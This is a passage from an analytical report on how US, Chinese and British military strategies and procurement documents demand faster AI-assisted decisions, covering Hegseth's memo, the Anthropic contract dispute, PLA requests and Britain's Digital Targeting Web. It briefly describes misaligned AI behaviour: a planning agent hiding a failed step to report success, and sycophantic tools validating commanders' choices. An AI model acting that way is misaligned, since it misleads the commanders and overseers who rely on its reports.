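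Deployment velocity is clearly a form of fielding speed, but operational cycle time is ambiguous. A software engineer would probably take it to mean the time between updates, whereas an officer trained on Boyd's loop might take it to mean the time from spotting a target to striking it. If the Agent Network team shipped a correction every week, but the corrections made staff spend longer on each target, the team would do well by the engineer's definition and badly by the officer's.

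Neither measure comes with a limit on errors. Suppose a targeting cell cuts its cycle from 20 minutes to 10, while its rate of wrong identifications rises from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100. The shorter cycle would look like a success in a monthly report, but the cell would be handling twice as many targets at twice the error rate, so it would make four times as many wrong identifications per hour. A good measure of mission impact would reveal this. The memo calls for such a measure, but Hegseth left the CDAO to decide what it would contain.

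### The 30-day rule

Hegseth wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He therefore told the CDAO to agree on a schedule with AI companies so that the department can field each new model within 30 days of its public release. Fielding models this quickly would be "a primary procurement criterion" in future purchases.

The memo's most precise demand on vendors is its rule that deployment of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) must be possible within 30 days. A command could still decline a new model, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe the rule as a requirement to adopt the models within that time. They also write that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 mandated deployment within a month, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains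 no such deadline. In it, President Trump told agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and gave them 120 days to review their buying procedures.

There is a decent case for the rule. Commercial models have been improving so quickly that a year-old model may make mistakes that its successor wouldn't, so waiting for perfect assurance about the new model can leave staff with the less reliable of the two. But the new model may also fail where the old one didn't. An analyst who has learned that the current model confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers knows to check for that, and some of this knowledge stops applying when the model changes.

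A vendor can satisfy the 30-day criterion without showing that its model performs well at a military task. The only other primary procurement criterion Hegseth named was objectivity. Neither criterion helps a small company whose ship-recognition model is excellent but rarely needs updating, though the officials who write the solicitation are free to add accuracy. The 30-day criterion also favours companies that already have a route onto classified networks, because security approval for a system can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Hegseth's answer was to have offices accept one another's approvals and to set up a board that could waive internal rules.

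Programme managers have to reconcile these demands with legislation. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the memo as an "unambiguous mandate for wartime speeds" and discusses it alongside the binding provisions of the 2026 defence authorisation act. Hegseth's waiver board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it cannot waive the act's provisions.

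### Paying for what people use

Hegseth wanted the department to copy the competition among commercial AI companies. Under the memo, officials decide which tools to fund or retire based "principally" on measures of usage and mission impact.

Of the two, usage is much easier to count. Fortune (2026) reported Michael as saying that 80,000 staff were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, or about 43 percent of the department's workforce by Fortune's count. Fortune added that nobody had yet established whether the resulting work was any good.

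Sources also differ on what the user count measures. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes the 1.5 million as daily users of GenAI.mil. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* quotes an official's figure of 1.2 million "discrete users" by April, which could include anyone who logged in once. It also repeats a report that staff had created over 100,000 semi-autonomous agents within five weeks of getting a tool for building them. That is an impressive sign of enthusiasm, but it would be more useful to know how many of those agents were still in use a month later.

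Usage is some evidence of quality, because people tend to abandon software that wastes their time. It is weaker evidence when their superiors have told them to use it. Hegseth ordered a funding review of any exercise or experiment that doesn't "meaningfully incorporate" AI, so some of the growth must come from compliance. Usage figures also don't measure whether people check the output. If one planner accepts all 50 of a tool's recommendations and another rejects 20 of them for good reasons, both are recorded as using it 50 times.

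### What is "imperfect alignment"?

In the memo's section on speed, Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not explain what he meant by "alignment".

Among AI researchers, alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned planning agent might, for example, hide a failed step to report success. If Hegseth meant alignment in this sense, he was accepting some misbehaviour by military AI in exchange for speed. But the surrounding sentences are about learning, cycle times and adoption rates, and officials also use "alignment" for agreement between offices. If he meant that, he was telling commands not to wait for everybody to sign off, which is a much more ordinary instruction. The technical sense seems more likely in an AI strategy, although the text is ambiguous.

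Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than misalignment is too general to guide a buyer. He is probably right about a chatbot that drafts meeting notes, since thousands of people lose some time every day it is delayed, while a bad draft wastes a few minutes of one person's time. But an error by an agent that ranks targets may kill a family. Delay is also more harmful in some wars than in others. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk and no level of misalignment that would justify holding a system back, so a programme manager who took him literally could never cite misalignment as a reason to wait.

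Five months later, Trump's June memorandum asked for something close to alignment, though in different terms. It requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability means being able to monitor what a system does and correct it. The controllability requirement comes closer to a demand for audit logs than anything in Hegseth's memo, though neither document mentions logs.

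Hegseth's memo doesn't require human approval of strikes or explanations of a machine's recommendations. The closest it comes is a phrase about "interpretable results" from Project Grant, the deterrence project. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that Hegseth didn't cancel existing rules on human judgement, but warns that commanders may now interpret them differently. Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. In June, Trump gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

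### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic

AI companies usually publish policies that forbid certain uses of their models. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In a 12 January speech quoted by LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, he similarly defined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws governing" the department.

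Within weeks, the policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that gives these dates.

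Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In late August a federal judge called them "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

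The department's concern is reasonable, because a headquarters that plans around a tool needs to know that it will work during the operation, and voters can't remove a company's executives. Trump's June memorandum goes further, directing agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, notes that observers largely see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

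But "lawful" is a low standard for deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, is policy, not statute, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare in effect required human involvement by contract. Under the new wording, only the department decides whether to require it. Kane and Chaudhry are uneasy about companies setting such policy, but think the government's claim to be sole judge is weak while it can't properly test what it buys.

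The clause still allows some safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the dispute, and that it cites similar red lines but relies on contract terms and technical controls to enforce them. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, a related federal clause licenses the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" but doesn't define the phrase.

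### From the 2023 strategy to the Navy's

The Biden administration's 2023 adoption strategy already contained much of the January memo's emphasis on speed. An official Department of the Air Force summary presents the 2023 strategy as a way to make "rapid, well-informed decisions" for "enduring decision advantage". Defense One found that both strategies call for rapid adoption of commercial models, and that the 2026 version gives far more specific ways of doing it.

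The more important changes are in the ethical commitments and enforcement that accompany the push for speed. The Air Force's summary links the 2023 strategy to an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and to the department's responsible-AI policy with its ethical principles. Hegseth's memo contains no ethical principles, and its section on responsible AI is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memo also adds rankings, monthly reports and a threat to funding, so officials now face consequences for moving slowly.

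This complicates the idea that talk of decision advantage produces requirements for speed. The 2023 strategy used the phrase often but had fewer hard deadlines than a later document that doesn't use it, and whose main argument is that the United States is in a race with rivals to adopt AI. The older vocabulary still appears in announcements. When the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies for its most sensitive networks, it said they would help forces "maintain decision superiority across all domains of warfare", according to a report carried by PureSource News.

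The Department of the Navy came closer to measuring decision speed in its 2026 "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", which also covers the Marine Corps. The Decoder reported that the strategy's key measure is "Mean Time to Effect", the average time from capturing new data to a concrete military response or adaptation. The response could be a strike an hour later, or a change to a jamming device after a month of studying enemy signals. The measure therefore combines decision speed with fielding speed, and a good average could come from either.

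Measuring the average response time also gives staff a reason to skip slow checks. If nine responses take an hour each and a tenth takes 11 hours because staff hold it for a second check, the mean is two hours. If staff drop the second check and send that response in an hour too, the mean halves, whether or not the check would have found a mistake. Reporting the error rate alongside the mean would fix much of this problem.

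The Navy repeats Hegseth's judgement about imperfect alignment. It also plans an "AI War Council" that would pre-approve wartime changes to data-sharing, classification and deployment rules, much like the pre-approved authorities in JADC2. The Decoder reports that many of the measures are due by the end of December 2026 and that the Navy aims to double the number of qualified data and AI engineers by 2029, but it doesn't mention a maximum for Mean Time to Effect.

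### What the programmes demand

Programmes for commanders and their staffs show more clearly what officials want the machines to do. One of these, Thunderforge, predates the memo. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, hired Scale AI to build its planning tools for American headquarters in the Pacific and Europe. The unit complained that staffs planned with decades-old methods that couldn't keep up with modern war. This complaint is about how long planning takes, so a tool could address it without producing better plans.

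The Department of War has given a public but vague figure for Agent Network's speed. In its June 2026 launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department promised agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". It didn't publish how many seconds it would accept, how many options the agents must produce or how often those options must be sound. Three regional commands are partners in the project, which builds on software from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

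Asking for options "within seconds" could also limit what the AI itself can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and so will make things up when a task needs more. This is too pessimistic about current systems, which can work through a hard problem at length and call on other software. But working at length takes time, and a strict limit on response time would restrict how much of it they can do. Agent Network can partly avoid this problem because its agents scan continuously and may have done most of the work before a commander asks.

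The announcement is firmer about the role of people than Hegseth's memo. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision, and it promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". These commitments are useful, but they are in a press release, and a commander who approves an option after five seconds could still count as "in charge". A contract would have to turn the commitments into requirements that testers can check, such as a record of what the commander saw and for how long.

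Keeping records may be especially difficult with agents. An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and the article concludes that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told the outlet that agents had cut weeks of analysts' work to an afternoon, but that the danger was a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

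The Army had already had trouble tracking users' actions in Next Generation Command and Control, a system intended to give units in the field faster access to data and AI tools. Responsible Statecraft reported that a 2025 Army memo rated a version led by Anduril and Palantir "very high risk" and said "we cannot see what users are doing". The memo also said the Army couldn't control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. Without a record of users' actions, nobody can later work out whether an officer examined a recommendation or clicked through it. Anduril said at the time that the memo described an outdated version.

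Public documents about the system contain little that a tester could measure. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a workshop where officials and companies discussed which AI capabilities to build first and what training data the Army could offer. The workshop followed a request for information about the system's data architecture. In a U.S. Army article, Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who is responsible for the programme, promised to deliver it "at the speed of relevance". The article also announced a July 2026 trial in which a full division would fight a mock enemy at the National Training Center. That could be a better test than timing decisions in an office, because an opposing force can exploit decisions that are fast but wrong.

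Network defence has a clearer reason for automatic action, because an intruder's software can act before people decide how to respond. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reported that in Project Griffin, the Army wants agents that read data from its network sensors and act against attackers automatically. Officials said the agents mustn't cost too much to run. They also recognised that a fast system could make things worse, and asked companies to ensure that the agents don't give attackers new ways in. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," an Army official said.

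### The July deadline

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed Hegseth's July deadline for initial demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had said nothing about the projects' status.

Some of the projects were clearly active. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users, and Agent Network launched in June. Under Swarm Forge, troops in Florida had sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks in January, and a second event with 25 companies was scheduled for June, according to Potomac Officers Club. Kane and Chaudhry's claim therefore probably applies to the whole set of demonstrations. A launch announcement or a user count doesn't meet the standard in the memo, which called for demonstrations by the units that would take over the tools, and for "measurable outcomes". The department had ordered monthly figures on deployment velocity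 and cycle time for all seven projects. Publishing even a few of those figures would show whether officials had found a way to measure outcomes as well as speed.

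## What do Chinese doctrine and procurement requests ask for?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also want AI to speed up command decisions, but treat this as one stage of a longer modernisation plan. In 2020 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the commission that runs the military, summed up the plan as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". According to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), the PLA first acquires modern weapons, then connects them digitally, and finally uses AI to manage the data they produce, automate weapons and reach decisions sooner. Chinese writers call war at this last stage "intelligentized" warfare.

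As of 2024, the PLA had published no official guidance on how to fight such a war, and Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, thought the PLA was deliberately keeping its definitions vague. Outsiders piece the doctrine together from white papers, textbooks and PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, cautions that articles in PLA Daily have the military's tacit endorsement but are part of a debate.

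### Information dominance and faster command

Under PLA doctrine, success in any kind of fighting depends on information dominance, which roughly means collecting and using information better than the enemy. In Dahm's account, the PLA would first try to crash an opponent's information networks, then attack the disconnected units one by one with long-range weapons. If the first step worked well enough, the PLA might not need to destroy many of those units.

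The PLA can also gain decision advantage by slowing its opponent, because being faster depends on both sides' speeds. Suppose two headquarters each take 20 minutes to decide. If one jams the other's network and raises the other's decision time to an hour, it gains the same three-to-one lead as if it had cut its own time to under seven minutes, and its staff can still spend 20 minutes on each decision.

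Chinese authors also want to speed up their own side. In an article translated in The Strategist's *China military watch*, a writer named Tang argues that whoever completes the cycle of detection, judgement, decision and action fastest "can strip the enemy of reaction time". Dahm found others who call decision-making the bottleneck in the OODA loop. In PLA Daily in January 2025, two authors from an air defence brigade proposed that headquarters post a live list of targets. Software would then pick the weapons and assign the strikes, "autonomously closing the kill chain". They called this "order dispatch", which is similar to the Uber comparison that American officials use for JADC2.

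Wang and colleagues found that PLA Daily published one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains between January 2024 and July 2025. But they found only conceptual discussion of faster OODA loops, with no concrete applications or published results. By contrast, units in several provinces had reported using AI to run warehouses. Secrecy could explain some of the difference, because an army has more reason to hide how it uses AI for targeting than for managing stock.

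### More than 9,000 requests

Procurement documents are better evidence of what the PLA wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids, especially from companies that had never worked with it.

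The researchers used keyword searches and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to pick out the AI-related documents from a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated each document into English and extracted the main details, and the researchers checked a subset of its work. They then read a large share of the documents themselves, consulting the Chinese originals, to find those about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

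The researchers counted any non-medical document that "may involve" AI, including purchases of data, chips and vehicles. Some of the documents only announce an intention to buy or ask for a price. The total shows that the PLA is looking to buy a very wide range of AI-related products, but it doesn't mean that China is building 9,000 military AI systems.

| Purpose | What the PLA wanted | Standard that the study reports |
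|---|---|---|
| Joint fire and reconnaissance | Communications with "low response latency, and high reliability" | None |
| Combining intelligence | "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location" | None |
| Directing aircraft | Simultaneous control of airborne assets | More than 80, over more than 200 miles |
| Forecasting | "trend prediction for certain types of events" | None |
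| Watching vehicles | Tracking in real time | At least 350 at once |
| Recognising faces | Identification from a side view | Up to 97% accuracy at a 60-degree angle |

The first request is the only one quoted in the study's discussion of command and targeting that explicitly mentions speed, and it concerns a network's response time rather than how quickly a person decides.

Automatic correlation would save analysts work by putting a radar track, a satellite image and an intercepted radio call from the same spot into one file. But it could attach the radio call to the wrong vehicle when two are parked close together, so a buyer would want to know how often that happens.

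The demand to control 80 aircraft at once is about scale. Probasco and colleagues don't say how many operators the PLA had in mind, but Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 report on Chinese state television in which one person controlled more than 200 drones. Giving each of 200 drones 15 seconds of attention would take 50 minutes, so in practice the operator supervises the swarm and leaves most decisions about individual drones to software.

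Many of the other requests sought help with finding things. The PLA wanted AI to detect submarines in sonar data, build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and work out satellites' orbits. Probasco and colleagues see a persistent effort to counter American strengths at sea and in space. These requirements plausibly respond to a specific threat, since US submarines are hard to detect and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan.

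According to the study's summary, the requests reflect a desire to "speed military decision-making" and make operations more precise. That is a fair reading of the requests and doctrine together, but the quoted requests alone are better evidence of a desire to collect and combine more data.

The delivery schedules are much more explicit about speed, but they concern how quickly systems are fielded. Many requests set short deadlines, often three to six months after contract signing, and most have fairly small budgets. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes and doesn't expect all of them to succeed. The PLA also holds itself back somewhat by excluding companies less than three years old from many requests.

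The study has serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They saw no classified documents. They didn't count requests by task or technique, because many were too vague or covered several at once, so the study doesn't show what share concerned targeting. The original requests are no longer online, and the authors withheld citations because the documents are sensitive, though they invite readers to contact them. Other researchers therefore can't easily check whether the quoted requests are typical. The study also doesn't establish which projects produced anything that works.

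### Software for officers the PLA doesn't trust

Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA also buys decision-support systems because it hopes they will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA calls this problem the "five incapables", which Wang and colleagues say refers to officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

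None of the quoted requests mentions officers' abilities, and the evidence for this motive comes mostly from other sources. The study's summary presents it as the PLA's view, but its takeaways say only that the PLA "may be" particularly interested for this reason, and cite an earlier article by Bresnick. Still, China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, and Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) also finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a quick way to compensate for a lack of combat experience.

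A buyer who wants AI to help inexperienced officers should want different software from one who mainly wants speed. The software might explain why a plan could fail, or require a second review of a risky one. A sensible test would measure how much it improved the officer's decisions, which might take longer to make. But an officer who can't judge a situation will probably also struggle to judge the software's account of it. Some Chinese writers recognise this. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that users must understand AI's limits and ask it the right questions, since a model can't take responsibility for what follows.

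### Chinese doubts about the machines

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 of them discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and most of the rest came from the defence industry and universities.

Many of these writers worried about data. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records were still on paper. Others pointed out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on exercise data may behave differently in a war. Data from real battles might not solve the problem either, because deception and confusion make it hard to label afterwards what each sensor detected.

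The authors also doubted that commanders would trust recommendations they couldn't trace, and warned that systems might fail in unfamiliar conditions or hit civilians and friendly troops. Several thought China's testing was inadequate. They wrote that it had too few agreed standards and that no test could cover every situation an autonomous weapon might face.

Some of these complaints are out of date. Current models can plainly reason beyond mathematical calculation, which PLA authors had written that AI couldn't do. But a better model doesn't supply missing combat data, and Wang and colleagues found that articles from 2024 and 2025 still described the shortage. By then PLA authors were also worrying about hallucinations and "information cocoons", in which a commander stops looking for explanations that the software hasn't offered.

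A later PLA Daily article, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The article said sycophancy could validate choices a commander had already made and increase the risk of miscalculation and collateral damage. A sycophantic planning tool might do well on a test of decision speed, because a commander has less to consider when the tool raises no objections.

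### Who keeps command?

PLA Daily usually answers such worries by saying that a person stays in charge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes this as a promise the newspaper has repeated for years and may no longer be able to keep. Under that promise, machines can sort data and draft options, but the commander keeps authority and responsibility. A New Year's Eve article quoted by DT Next likewise said that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment".

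The Communist Party has its own reasons to insist on this. It wants control over the military, so software that makes command decisions is a political risk as well as a technical one. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists political risk among the obstacles PLA researchers see to AI-enabled command. Central control can also cancel out the time that software saves. If a program drafts a plan in one minute but approval takes two hours, doubling the program's speed saves only 30 seconds. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit what it gets out of decision support. But AI could also strengthen central control by letting senior leaders follow and direct units they once had to leave to local officers.

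Human authority over an operation doesn't guarantee that anybody checks each target. A general could approve an attack and leave software to assign the strikes, much as proposed in the air defence article. PLA Daily published both that article and the reassurances about human judgement.

### Do the requests mention testing, accuracy or approval?

Probasco and colleagues quote no PLA requests for targeting or decision software that require error limits, trials in unfamiliar conditions or human approval of the results. Such requirements might appear if the PLA were acting on these doubts.

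Other requests show that the PLA can write measurable accuracy requirements when it wants to. Besides the 97 percent figure for faces, one request demanded cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. Another, for detecting deepfakes, asked for three benchmark datasets, which a buyer could use to compare detectors.

But the lack of standards for targeting is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't care about accuracy there. The researchers quoted short passages to show the range of what the PLA wanted, not to audit its safeguards. The PLA could also have put test conditions in technical annexes or contracts it never published. The public evidence doesn't show whether the PLA requires human approval. Someone with access to the full documents could find out by counting how many targeting requests contain an acceptance test, an error limit or an approval step.

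### Each side points to the other

Chinese authors have long used American programmes to argue that China should move faster on military AI. The articles Dahm read in 2020 cited the Pentagon's AI strategy and its new AI centre as signs of American ambition, and their writers all believed that China was well behind. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that an April 2026 PLA Daily commentary called the use of AI in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

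Americans make the same argument about China. Probasco and colleagues write that China's short acquisition timelines "should further motivate U.S. leaders to support defense acquisition reform", though they also call for responsible adoption and talks with Beijing. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The introduction to an English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a PLA Daily article, quotes this recommendation and notes that Americans often cite China as a reason to race.

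Bresnick noticed that experts in each country tend to think the other is ahead. Both may be sincere, because they see their own side's failures up close and mostly hear about the other's plans and successes. But they are often comparing different things. PLA Daily pointed to AI that American forces had used in a war, while American analysts cite three-to-six-month deadlines for Chinese companies to deliver prototypes, some of which may never reach a headquarters.

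## What do Britain, NATO and other states ask for?

Britain demands faster targeting in much the same language as the United States, but it also has a detailed public rulebook for military AI. The demands and the rulebook come from the same ministry, and they aren't always consistent.

The demand for speed centres on the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to link sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the British services. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) called for a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. According to the review, the web creates "choice and speed in deciding" how to attack a target. But more choice can slow the decision. A commander who can pick between a jet, a drone and a cyber attack has more to weigh than one with a single artillery battery, unless software narrows the options first.

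The reviewers wanted the ministry to evaluate its forces every year on six measures, including "speed of decision-making", but set no figure for it. They did set figures for buying equipment. Projects worth over £20 million took an average of 6.5 years to reach a contract, and the reviewers proposed limits of two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) describes the review's common theme as "tempo dominance", the maxim that "the side that learns and adapts fastest, wins". This maxim is about learning, so a force could follow it while taking as long as before over each strike.

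John Healey, then defence secretary, made the other claim when he announced more than £1 billion for the web in May 2025. He promised forces "the ability to act at speeds never seen before" in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. The ministry based its argument on Ukraine, whose troops had helped stop the Russian advance early in the war by quickly finding and attacking large numbers of targets.

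Some of the ministry's examples involve a real deadline. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, describes one in which drones approach a British base on an island. A ship shoots down some of them, and people at a nearby headquarters confirm the threat and send a jet after the rest. A drone 30 kilometres away, flying at 180 kilometres an hour, would reach the base in ten minutes. If confirming the threat and getting the jet into position takes 12 minutes, the drone arrives first. Eight minutes would be enough, and cutting that to four would help much less, mainly by adding a margin for mistakes. An official could therefore use the drone's speed to write a time limit that also showed how many minutes were available for checking.

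British officials have been reluctant to write such limits. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025), by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that officials told companies their objective was simply an "increase [in] targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030". RUSI accepts that a loose goal lets the ministry adjust as technology changes, but points out that nobody can judge progress without measurable outcomes. It also found that the command leading the work could coordinate the armed services but had little power to compel them, and that the web's teams would have no dedicated funding until 2027, the year the web is due.

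Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told parliament in February 2026 that the first elements of the UK's Digital Targeting Web were still due that year and that the web was "not a single, discrete system" (Allison, 2026, *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year*). This loose definition makes the deadline easier to meet, since almost any useful connection between two existing systems could count as a first element.

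### ASGARD and the "decision accelerators"

The British Army's main contribution is Project ASGARD, a digital system whose prototype it tested during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. POST quotes its aim as helping soldiers attack targets "from much greater distances", but the purchasing documents put more stress on decisions. In May 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAfD) Open Framework* (2025) gave companies advance notice of a framework (a standing arrangement for awarding contracts) that would be ASGARD's main means of delivery and would pay for "continuous developments and accelerants of advanced digital 'Decision' capabilities".

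A planning notice followed in June. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAI/010 Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025) gave an indicative value of £180 million, which may have changed since. The name of the purchase uses the rhetoric directly, as did the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints. A company that reads a call for decision accelerators will reasonably offer speed, and a tool that makes officers slower but more accurate would look out of place. However, both notices came before the competition, and how much the buyer values speed depends on the criteria for ranking bids and accepting the finished software.

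### What the ministry asked industry to build

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) is the fullest public statement of what the web must do. The ministry released it on 20 March 2026 as the basis for a year of talks with companies, and planned to update it every quarter. It opens by arguing that British forces must "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster" than their adversaries. Gen. John Murray used the same five verbs to define decision dominance for the US Army in 2021, but the British version leaves out his "more effectively".

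Under one guiding principle, companies should "assume automation" and design for "machine-speed operations". This is broader than the request in a speech Allison quotes, in which Rear Adm. Paul Stroude wanted information to flow "at machine speed, securely, and seamlessly across classifications". Moving a drone image between two networks in a millisecond does not reduce the time an officer has to examine it, but running an operation at machine speed would leave the officer no time.

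The ministry's detailed requests are more careful than that principle. They fall into six groups, from sharing data to training staff, and the ones that affect targeting decisions most directly are these:

| Request | Demand for speed or automation | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Software must identify potential targets and present them to users automatically | Must work on contested networks |
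| Targeting documents | Displays quicker and easier to use than today's manual process | Users can trace the source of the information |
| Human-machine teaming | Less time to complete the whole targeting process | People stay in the loop; decisions keep their "robustness and integrity" |
| System updates | Staff grasp the effect of a change without lengthy assurance | Explainable assessments, with evidence kept for later scrutiny |

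In the third request, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for a shorter "end-to-end" time for a defined mission or scenario. This is a sensible measure, though the ministry gives no target time. If testers follow that wording, they will count the time people spend validating the software's output, which the US Air Force left out of its headline times for machine-generated plans. A supplier would then gain from making its recommendations easy to check, but it could also gain from persuading people to check less, so the error rate should be measured too. The ministry notes that secrecy limited what it could publish, and it may have set target times elsewhere.

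The Challenge Book's safeguard on human involvement seems to be misworded. It asks for people to stay involved throughout, but describes them as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Taken literally, this leaves the decisions to the machine, and a contract that copied the sentence would give the supplier that instruction. The ministry almost certainly meant that AI should do the augmenting, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate AI outputs against the rules of engagement.

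The ministry also asked how to produce an "auditable record of the digital decision chain", and its guiding principles call for audit trails that nobody can alter. The US Army's prototype command system lacked this kind of record.

### When the rules forbid using AI

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for military AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (a Joint Service Publication is an internal rulebook for the armed forces and their ministry). It covers AI from research to disposal, and its examples include target recognition and software that develops courses of action. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice, so the verb largely determines how strong each safeguard is.

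Britain's written rules limit its own pursuit of speed, and several of the compulsory ones could slow a project down or stop it. Developers must define performance targets for the conditions in which the AI will work and show that it meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous. They must also test realistic edge cases and show that the system behaves safely in situations it wasn't designed for. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it. If a system is so hard to assure that the risk is too great, "AI must not be adopted".

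The rule on updates affects fast fielding most directly. It requires developers who retrain a model to test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can make a model worse at things it could already do, a fault called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that has just learned to recognise a new type of air defence vehicle may have become worse at telling an ambulance from an armoured car, and testing it only on the new vehicle would not reveal this.

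The ministry's Challenge Book, however, imagines a system whose continuous automatic reviews let managers understand the effect of each change without "long and process driven assurance". This can be compatible with JSP 936. A computer could rerun 10,000 stored test images overnight after every update, which would be quick and would properly check the model's old abilities. An automatic summary of which files had changed would also be quick, but it wouldn't satisfy JSP 936. Even the image test would be limited, because old images can't show how the model handles a camouflage pattern the enemy adopted last week.

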